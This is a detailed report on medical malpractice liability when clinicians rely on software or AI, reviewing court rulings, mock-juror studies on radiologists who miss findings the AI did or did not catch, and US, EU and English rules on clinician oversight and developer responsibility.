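Appellate courts have ruled on very few injuries in which a clinician relied on software, and no court in the rulings below decided when a doctor should have noticed that the software was wrong. In a 2024 review, Mello and Guha went through 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some outside medicine. They found that courts don't appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so rulings on fairly simple programs may shape how judges treat newer tools.

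The medical cases fall into three groups. Some concern software that manages care or resources, such as an order-entry system. Others concern software that a clinician consulted about a patient's care, which includes decision support. The rest concern software inside devices, including an infusion pump that gave a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly. The type of software can affect which law applies. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the claimants alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice because that software did administrative work.

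Mello and Guha give several reasons why patients struggle in court. Courts hesitate to apply product liability law to software because it is not a tangible object, and federal clearance of a device can block some claims in state courts. Most states also require a patient who sues a manufacturer to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. The patient also has to show how and why the software made the error, which is very hard when nobody can explain a model's output.

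These obstacles mostly protect developers. A patient who sues a doctor doesn't have to find the flaw in the software, so suing the doctor may be easier.

### Must doctors question a "normal" result?

The case closest to this question is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 ruling by Alabama's Supreme Court that FindLaw publishes in full. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect at 56, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

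The clinic's staff gave him a set of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas. HeartWise's employees entered them into its software, which compared them with screening protocols and labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

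His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial judge gave all of them summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. On appeal, the Supreme Court revived her negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic.

Mello and Guha write that this claim could go to trial because of the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right decision independently. But the judges' reason was that the doctors had never asked for summary judgment on negligence, so the trial judge had no authority to grant it. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the doctors had been careless, so *Sampson* is not authority for a duty to question software. The dissenting judges would have left even this part of the judgment alone, because the widow had not first pointed out the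 mistake to the trial judge.

The facts would also have made it an awkward case for creating one. One of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that HeartWise received only the measurements. The report also described his electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal, but that was the doctor's own reading. Of the widow's experts, a family doctor accepted that the ECG could be read as normal, but a cardiologist thought its quality was too poor to interpret.

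Neither expert testified that the software should have flagged a problem. The cardiologist instead blamed the clinic for screening a 29-year-old man with a program designed for people in their 50s. If the doctors were negligent, their mistake may have been choosing the wrong test or leaving the images unread, neither of which depends on whether the software made an error.

As for the developer, the judges held that interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists were the doctors' responsibilities, partly because HeartWise's licence left final decisions about care to the clinic. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of how contracts can protect developers.

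That protection has limits. The judges accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. A patient who could prove that a tool's thresholds were wrong might do better. The widow's claim that HeartWise's advertising had misled her husband also survived, so calling a product a mere aid in the contract may not protect a developer from liability if it promises more on its website.

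### Who can testify that the advice was wrong?

A patient may be able to prove that a program's advice was bad medicine without explaining how the program works. In *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, Weiss (2018) describes *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a New Jersey case about a woman who died of a blocked coronary artery. Her doctor had prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine together for weight loss. Her husband sued the doctor and the company that supplied the doctor's software, which had allegedly endorsed the combination.

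His expert witness, a cardiologist, said that the program should not have included this combination because its dangers were well known. The trial judge excluded the cardiologist's testimony because he was not a software expert, then granted both defendants summary judgment. New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed in March 2018, holding that the cardiologist didn't need to understand the software because his criticism was about the drugs, and he had the clinical experience to judge whether they were appropriate.

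The ruling should help patients whose doctors relied on opaque tools. Even if nobody can explain why a chatbot recommended penicillin, any competent doctor can testify that it was the wrong drug for a patient allergic to it. The ruling is less useful when the clinician can't judge the output independently, as with a risk score calculated from 60 items.

The Appellate Division decided only that the expert could give his opinion, and did not rule that either defendant had been negligent. Weiss lists three questions that it did not address:

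- whether a program has to meet a standard of care, and who could say what that standard is
- how a patient can prove that the program caused the harm when only a doctor could prescribe the drugs
- whether a supplier could defend itself by showing that it had told the doctor to read the drugs' labels.

Liothyronine's label carried warnings against using it for weight loss and against combining it with drugs like phendimetrazine. A doctor who checked the label would have seen that the advice was dangerous, so the error was one of the easier kinds to catch. Weiss presumes that courts would require the doctor to exercise proper medical judgement whatever the program recommended. That prediction seems likely to be right, but it is not part of the ruling.

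### Can software's output defend a doctor?

Lawyers can also use software after an injury to argue that the doctor's mistake was reasonable, as they did in *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2004). Diane Gray learned in March 2000 that she had breast cancer, and claimed that a radiologist had overlooked suspicious specks of calcium on her June 1998 mammogram. Michael Ulissey, an expert witness for the radiologist, later ran the 1998 film through computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marked nothing. The jury found for the radiologist.

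Gray's lawyers argued that the CAD result was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The appeal judges disagreed because hearsay has to come from a person, and this result came from a computer's calculations on an X-ray.

The judges did not decide whether CAD was reliable enough to count as expert evidence, because Gray's lawyers had not raised that objection at the trial. They considered only whether admitting the CAD evidence had clearly made the trial unfair, and concluded that it had not, because her side's expert evidence was weak anyway. Both of her experts had already seen later mammograms showing the cancer, and one admitted that she had noticed nothing suspicious on the 1998 film until she saw them. Another defence expert had read the films in date order, so he did not know about the cancer when he judged the first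 one.

Commentators have read more into the ruling than the judges decided. Ridley, in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door to future rulings*, reports on a journal article that said the ruling accepted CAD results as "reliable supportive evidence" of what reasonable care may be. But the judges had expressly left open whether the testimony should have been excluded. AuntMinnie (2005) names Ulissey and the defence lawyer among the article's authors, so the article was not neutral.

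A future claimant would have good grounds to challenge such evidence. Ulissey testified that if CAD leaves a calcium deposit unmarked, the chance that the film shows no malignant calcium is over 99%. That puts the false omission rate (the share of a tool's negative results that are wrong) below 1%. But only about four in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so if his figure came from ordinary screening, even software that never marked anything would have a false omission rate of about 0.4%. A rate below 1% is therefore very weak evidence about a film from a woman who turned out to have cancer.

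The result also depends on the software. According to AuntMinnie, CAD did not always give the same marks when it processed the same film twice, and new versions could change the results. Different products also give different results, as the three bleed detectors in Stockholm did. A hospital defending against the claim by the man with the missed bleed could therefore run his scan through several tools and show the court only one that found nothing, while his lawyers could pick one that found the blood. A court would need to know how many tools each side had tried and how often each tool misses bleeds of that kind.

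Nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced the jury in *Gray*, but AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) summarises mock-jury research suggesting that an AI's findings can affect how people judge a radiologist. The radiologist in *Gray* had not relied on CAD when reading the film, so the case doesn't address automation bias.

### If the doctor should have noticed, is the developer off the hook?

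The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, partly answered this question in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). In April 2016, a surgeon in Virginia, Alexandra Booth, removed the gall bladder of 25-year-old Michael Taylor. He had sleep apnoea, so at 4:34 that afternoon she ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen.

Cerner's ordering software prompted her to choose how often the order should recur, and she chose "once". Without her knowledge, this changed the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The new time appeared only on a later list of her 30 orders, where she had to scroll to see most of the details. She approved them all as a group without noticing the new time. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive, and he had suffered brain damage.

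This software gave no advice, so it was not strictly decision support, but Booth's mistake resembles an omission error. She had used the system for several years, and the first screen gave her no reason to check the second.

Taylor's family settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge gave Cerner summary judgment, partly because the family's experts had not ruled out mistakes by Booth and the nurses as causes. The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, so the family had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of them. Booth's mistake would excuse Cerner only if Cerner had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree".

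The majority also held that a jury could reasonably find the design defective, because the family's experts had identified specific features that violated industry standards for usable software. A doctor at another hospital had complained in 2009 that the software had delayed a patient's medicine until the next day, so Cerner arguably knew of the danger.

Judge Wilkinson dissented, calling the case "a simple, classic case of negligence" by the people caring for Taylor. The software had displayed the right start time on the second screen, and the hospital had used it for six years without a mishap. Staff had also failed to act on the anaesthetist's separate order for oxygen monitoring, and had not checked Taylor's vital signs for five and a half hours.

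The dissent makes a fair case against the surgeon and the staff, but that doesn't clear Cerner. A screen that shows the wrong time makes a mistake more likely, and a developer can correct the screen for every hospital at once. Still, the ruling has limited force because the majority held only that a jury should decide the claim, and the opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts in the circuit.

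### Lawsuits over AI

Newer lawsuits involve AI more directly. The Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a claim by Erin Ralph, who had sinus surgery in Texas in June 2022. Her surgeon was using the TruDi Navigation System, in which AI helps show where instruments are inside the patient's head. The lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him. According to Futurism's *Cut Carotids*, she says that he injured a carotid artery as a result and that she later had a stroke.

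A second patient, Donna Fernihough, has made a similar claim in federal court about an operation in May 2023. MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* reports that Acclarent, which both women are suing, has denied her allegations. At least ten patients were reportedly injured in operations involving the device between late 2021 and November 2025. However, Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* notes that such reports to the US regulator are not designed to establish causes, and that AI's role is unclear.

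Both women blame the device. If either proves it was wrong, the defence could argue that the surgeon should have noticed, and the court might then have to decide how far a surgeon can rely on such a tool.

A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2026 concerns advice that ChatGPT gave directly to a patient, so there was no clinician whose duty was to catch the error (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

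### What no ruling has settled

Under these rulings, a doctor can criticise a program's advice without being a software expert, at least in New Jersey, and a computer's reading of a scan is not hearsay in Ohio. The rulings also give some guidance on when developers are liable. None of them decides whether a competent doctor would have caught a particular wrong output, whether to compare the doctor with colleagues who use the same tool, or whether automation bias can excuse a miss. They also don't address a doctor who rejected correct advice. Black and colleagues found little case law on the duty of care, causation or the division of liability when AI tools injure patients.

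Settlements may be one reason. Taylor's family settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, so no court ruled on whether she should have noticed the start time. If hospitals tend to settle the clearest cases of a missed error, appeal judges will rarely see them.

Litigation is also slow. The appeal ruling came about four years after Gray's diagnosis, more than six years after Taylor's injury and more than seven after Sampson's death. At that pace, an appellate ruling on an injury in 2026 would arrive between about 2030 and 2034, when the tool involved may well be obsolete.

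Legislatures could act sooner. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. Such a law might still raise the question the courts have left open. If, under the instructions for a bleed detector, radiologists must read every scan themselves, a radiologist who skims a scan after seeing "no bleed" has arguably not used the tool as intended.

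## How do jurors judge a doctor who used AI?

When a malpractice claim goes to trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent. Courts have still decided too few cases involving AI to show how jurors think, so researchers give members of the public an invented case, vary what the AI did, and compare the verdicts.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the most relevant of these experiments, which involved 1,334 US adults, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of these participants, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Cheng and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that participants answered one question, whether the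 radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

Each participant read one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the plaintiff.

| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
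| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had caught the missed finding. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein describes this as a possible "AI penalty". Some penalty seems fair, since a correct flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again that one working alone does not have.

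### When the AI missed it too

The man with the missed bleed would be suing a radiologist who did not notice the AI's error. In the version of the experiment that matches his case, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when the radiologist had not used AI. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 65.2%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

AuntMinnie's conclusion that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the radiologist is a little too definite. With about 130 people reading each version, the true effect in the bleed case could be anywhere from 18 percentage points in the radiologist's favour to 6 points against. Averaged over both cases, the AI's agreement helped the radiologist by 4 points, give or take 8. So "the AI missed it too" is probably a weak defence, but jurors don't seem to hold the AI's error against the doctor.

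An older experiment found that computer aids gave doctors more protection from blame. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 320 medical students and undergraduates judged cases in which a patient had come to harm. They blamed the doctor less for agreeing with a computer aid, or for following it against their own opinion, than for using no aid. A doctor who rejected the aid's advice got about as much blame as one who had no aid, whereas Bernstein's participants judged such doctors much more harshly. The results may differ because people now expect more of software than they did in 2006, but the two experiments also used different cases and kinds of participants.

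Bernstein's versions of the case differed only in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI found and how accurate it was. They therefore can't show how jurors would react to evidence that the radiologist skimmed the scan because the software reported no bleed. A log showing that the radiologist had the scan open for eight seconds might matter far more to a jury than the AI's result.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

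Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. In the bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 50% to 34% when participants learned that the AI's false omission rate was 1%. It fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that the false discovery rate was 50%, which removed the AI penalty. In the lung cancer case, the shares also fell, but by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance.

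In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that people are prone to "magical thinking about AI" and that seeing error rates reminds them it can fail. Participants may also have reasoned that the bleed might have been hard to see if a tool whose negative results are 99% right missed it, and that dismissing a flag seemed less careless if half of the tool's flags were false alarms.

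But as with the CAD result in *Gray*, a low false omission rate is less impressive than it sounds. If 4.5% of scans show a bleed, as in Stockholm, a tool could miss one bleed in five and still have a rate of about 1%. Jurors also learn little from the rate about how visible a particular bleed was. They would learn more from how often competent radiologists find the bleeds that a tool misses. The on-call doctors in Stockholm found ten of the 17 that the best tool missed, which would help the patient's case.

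The 50% false discovery rate can also count against the radiologist, because it means a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, about 11 times the rate among all the Stockholm scans. A radiologist who knew this should have searched the scan with great care. The figure is a decent excuse only if the radiologist did so and had a reason to reject the flag.

Bernstein's team tested only figures that a defence lawyer might choose. A patient's lawyer could reply with others, such as the share of bleeds the tool detects or, if it is high, the share of its flags that are correct. Nobody has tested how jurors react when both sides present error rates.

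### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

A 2026 study by the same group, published in *Nature Health*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors needed to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that dissolves clots. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The drug worsened the bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

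Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the double-read version, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

| | Participants | Found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
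| Single read | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Double read | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is very unlikely to be chance. A double read brought the share close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so it seems to have removed most or all of the AI penalty. But the radiologist in the double-read version both looked at the scan twice and made a decision before using the AI, and the experiment can't show which of these affected participants' judgments. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the study, leaves both explanations open.

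The AI was right in both versions, so nobody knows whether a double read would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed. It might help less, because it may work by removing the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, and a radiologist who misses the same bleed as the AI faces no such penalty. But a recorded first opinion would answer the accusation that the radiologist went along with the software. The patient's lawyer would probably make that accusation at a real trial, but neither of Bernstein's experiments included it.

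### Following or rejecting treatment advice

Jurors may also have to judge a doctor's response to an AI's treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a case devised by Price and colleagues. A hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the chosen dose harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. The researchers surveyed US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 answers.

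Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts do not use juries in these cases and rely heavily on independent medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
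|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, a doctor's rating rose by 1.22 points if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. Participants rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. This conflicts with the analysis by Price and colleagues, in which liability depends on whether the doctor provided standard care, regardless of what the AI recommended.

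The doctors who accepted the advice had made commission errors, because the AI was wrong in those versions, while those who rejected it had overridden correct advice. So participants were more forgiving of doctors who failed to catch an AI error than of doctors who wrongly thought they had found one.

Tacconelli and colleagues consider the result stable because US adults ranked the four decisions in the same order as before. But the AI's support helped the doctor by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as it had earlier. Attitudes may have changed, or the new participants may have differed from the earlier ones. Among the German physicians, the AI's support clearly helped a doctor who gave the unusual dose, by 0.76 points. The smaller gain for a doctor who gave the standard dose could be due to chance.

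These ratings are not verdicts, and they are less relevant to a missed bleed, because choosing between two known doses is different from failing to see something. Nearly all the averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so most groups leaned towards calling the decision reasonable even though it had harmed the patient.

### How far to trust mock jurors

Real juries side with doctors much more often than Bernstein's participants did. HospiMedica's *Doctors win most malpractice cases that go to trial* reports that doctors won 79.6% of American verdicts. When Bernstein's radiologist hadn't used AI, only 44% of participants sided with the radiologist in the bleed case and 35% in the cancer case. Hospitals and insurers may settle the strongest claims, which would leave juries with weaker ones. Bernstein's participants also heard no defence witnesses. The differences between versions of each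 case are therefore better evidence of how AI affects jurors' judgments than the percentages are.

Only 4.5% of the claims that HospiMedica describes reached a verdict. Jurors' views still matter for the rest because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the likely verdict affects what the two sides will accept in a settlement.

The lack of expert witnesses is probably the most serious weakness. The *Nature Health* participants had to apply the level of care that radiologists ordinarily use, but nobody told them what radiologists ordinarily catch with or without AI, so they had to guess. Neither of Bernstein's experiments can show whether jurors would excuse a radiologist after hearing that most colleagues would have missed the bleed too. In a real trial, each side's expert would directly address whether most colleagues would have missed it.

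Participants also decided alone, whereas jurors discuss the case, which could enlarge or shrink the effect of AI. Suppose a court picks 12 people at random from participants like Bernstein's. There is a 56% chance that most of them initially side with the patient if the radiologist did not use AI, and a 92% chance if the AI caught the bleed. If juries went with their first majority, the 17-point gap between individuals would become a 36-point gap between verdicts. Discussion could instead shrink the effect if, for example, one juror points out that software often raises false alarms.

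An older experiment came closer to a real trial. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent jury-eligible adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. The same team's 2006 conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, reports 655 usable responses. The doctor's use of a scoring aid did not affect whether jurors thought the care was good enough. But among jurors who found against the doctor, those who had seen the doctor go against the aid's recommendation wanted a harsher punishment.

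So the software may influence the verdict less in a fuller trial. But the aid was a simple score based on the patient's symptoms, and jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who contradicted an AI tool.

### Agreeing with the AI, or ordering another test

Doctors who expect jurors to react like these participants have a strong reason to act on every flag, because dismissing a correct one makes them look much worse. Using AI gives them no comparable added reason to double-check a "no bleed" result. If they and the AI both miss a bleed, jurors will judge them about as they would judge a doctor without AI. They may still lose, since half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient in that situation.

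Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk when their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differs from the AI's. One also expected to be at fault if they trusted a machine and the patient then died by suicide.

There is slight evidence that such worries change what radiologists do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists decide whether patients needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray. The researchers wrote the "AI" results themselves and made some wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that these results would stay on file, and in another that they would not.

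| | Without AI | AI result not kept | AI result kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded scans when AI wrongly reported an abnormality | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancers when AI wrongly reported a normal X-ray | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Wrong AI results caused most of the errors, but radiologists ordered slightly more unneeded scans when they thought their disagreement with the AI would be recorded. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight false alarms, so the rise in unneeded scans from 80.5% to 86.0% is about two decisions out of 40. The rise in missed cancers from 26.7% to 33.0% could be due to chance. No radiologist in the experiment faced a real lawsuit, which could have made the effect of record-keeping look smaller than it is. Even if the effect is real, deleting AI results would be a poor remedy, because a patient may need them as evidence.

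Defensive medicine means ordering a test mainly to avoid being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that AI will lead to more of it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and everyone shares the cost. Fear of lawsuits already affects doctors without AI. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, 76.6% said they had reconsidered at least one decision because of possible litigation.

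An extra test after a flag is not always defensive. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans for bleeds, and half of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist examines all 100 and would dismiss 50, including two real bleeds. The radiologist is unsure about ten of those 50, including both bleeds. Repeating those ten scans would find both bleeds and add eight unnecessary scans. Repeating all 50 would find the same two bleeds and add 40 more scans that protect only the radiologist.

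## Who else is responsible for catching the error?

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit can order another scan, but usually can't retrain the software, add staff or hide the software's result until after a first reading. The developer and the hospital control those changes. Even so, many rules on medical AI rely on the clinician to catch any errors they don't prevent.

### What the rules ask of clinicians

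A 2025 Texas bill, SB 1188, originally required clinicians who used AI to review all its output "to ensure the accuracy" of the information. A House version still required them to check that AI-created records were accurate, according to a Texas Legislature summary. Legislators then removed that duty by amendment in favor of something milder.

The Texas Legislature's final text lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, no other law restricts the use, and they review all AI-created records in line with the state medical board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they used it. The law took effect on 1 September 2025 (TMLT, *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*). Violations can cost $5,000 to $250,000 each, depending on intent (the law firm Goodwin, *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools*, 2025).

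A doctor can review a record without checking the diagnosis. A radiologist could review an AI-drafted report, find it complete and properly signed, and still have missed the blood on the scan. A "no bleed" result may not produce any AI-created record to review. Obeying the Texas law would not show that a doctor had read the scan competently, though breaking it might count against the doctor in a malpractice claim.

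In 2025, Illinois went further for mental health care by requiring a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that AI generates.

Professional regulators hold the clinician responsible more broadly. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It expects them to be able to explain why they followed or departed from the advice. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. These statements make doctors responsible for their decisions but don't specify how much checking is enough. They also matter outside court, because a board can restrict a doctor's licence even if no patient has sued.

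A US federal rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by clinical algorithms and reduce the harm, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability for physicians. Its objection has some merit, because clinicians can seldom see this kind of error themselves. Finding the pattern usually takes a hospital's data on many patients.

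Starting in 2025, another federal rule required suppliers of electronic health records to disclose information about the predictive tools they provide, to help users judge such tools. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing most of these requirements. If it does, clinicians will still be responsible for spotting a tool's limits but will have less information about them.

### Software that a clinician can check

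The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patients' records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
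4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition in effect lets the clinician's review replace the FDA's. The table shows how the conditions probably apply to the tools in earlier examples.

| Tool | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Exempt | The clinician can look up the interaction |
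| Bleed detector | Regulated | It analyses images |
| Sepsis alert | Regulated | The decision is urgent, and a nurse can't rework the score |
| LLM that cites its sources | Unclear | It depends on the intended use and on what the clinician can review |

General-purpose chatbots are another gap in regulation. The AMA wrote in 2024 that tools like ChatGPT fell well outside the definition of a regulated device, even though doctors were starting to use them for clinical questions.

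The FDA discussed automation bias in its 2022 guidance on the exemption. It expected more errors when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, and when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. It still excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician short of time can't properly review the basis for the advice.

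The change may do little harm. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice far more often when it gave a list of five diagnoses than when it gave one. So the FDA's earlier preference for lists may have been mistaken, at least for lists that come with reasons.

The exemption itself has a bigger weakness, because it requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for the advice, even if they never do. The students in Skitka's study often failed to make even an easy check, and in most experiments explanations did not help clinicians catch errors. If Congress wanted the clinician's review to replace the FDA's, developers should arguably have to show that clinicians using the software catch its errors.

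American hospitals must report deaths that a regulated device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. But someone first has to suspect the device. If the man's record shows only that a radiologist reported his scan as normal, the hospital may treat the error as one doctor's mistake and never tell the developer that its software made the same mistake.

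### What European rules ask of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act requires developers and hospitals to support the person doing the checking. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must allow them to understand the tool's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

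Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, to follow the tool's instructions for use, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

Awareness of automation bias probably won't protect patients much, since neither warnings nor training prevented the bias in experiments. The duty to provide "support" could protect them more if regulators interpret it to include enough time for checking. But the Act sets no minimum, so anyone who accused a hospital of allowing too little time would need evidence of how long a competent check takes.

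These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk AI and to 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including most diagnostic software. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

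England's duties are narrower, but they already apply. Two NHS standards require the developers of health software and the organisations that use it to assess its risks, keep a log of known hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee safety. The man's hospital should therefore have considered in advance what would happen if its software missed a bleed. Relying on the radiologist to notice is a poor safeguard if the radiologist sees the software's result before opening the scan.

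### Can a developer rely on the doctor?

American courts created the learned-intermediary doctrine mainly for prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product might harm, but under this doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient. The doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

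A developer could make the same argument about AI. Suppose the developer warns in its instructions that the software misses some thin bleeds and that a radiologist must read every scan. If a radiologist ignores the instructions and misses a thin bleed, the developer could argue that it warned the right person.

But the comparison with drugs is weak for this kind of warning. A doctor who reads that two drugs are dangerous together can look for the second drug in the patient's chart. A radiologist who reads that the software misses one bleed in ten doesn't know which scans contain the missed bleeds, and can respond only by reading every scan in full. The warning may also go to the hospital department that bought the software and never reach the radiologist on call. In any case, the doctrine concerns warnings, so it does not excuse a defective design.

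Licences can protect developers in a similar way by leaving the final decision to the doctor, as HeartWise's did in *Sampson*. Some contracts go further with an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital that signs one may have to pay for injuries caused by a flaw in the developer's software. The developer, who is the only one able to fix the flaw, then has less reason to do so.

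The RISE Act, a bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers disclose how their models work and where they fail. This is sensible for errors that a doctor could catch with the disclosed information. But the bill would also protect developers when no doctor could have caught the error. The patient might then have nobody to sue, because the doctor was not careless.

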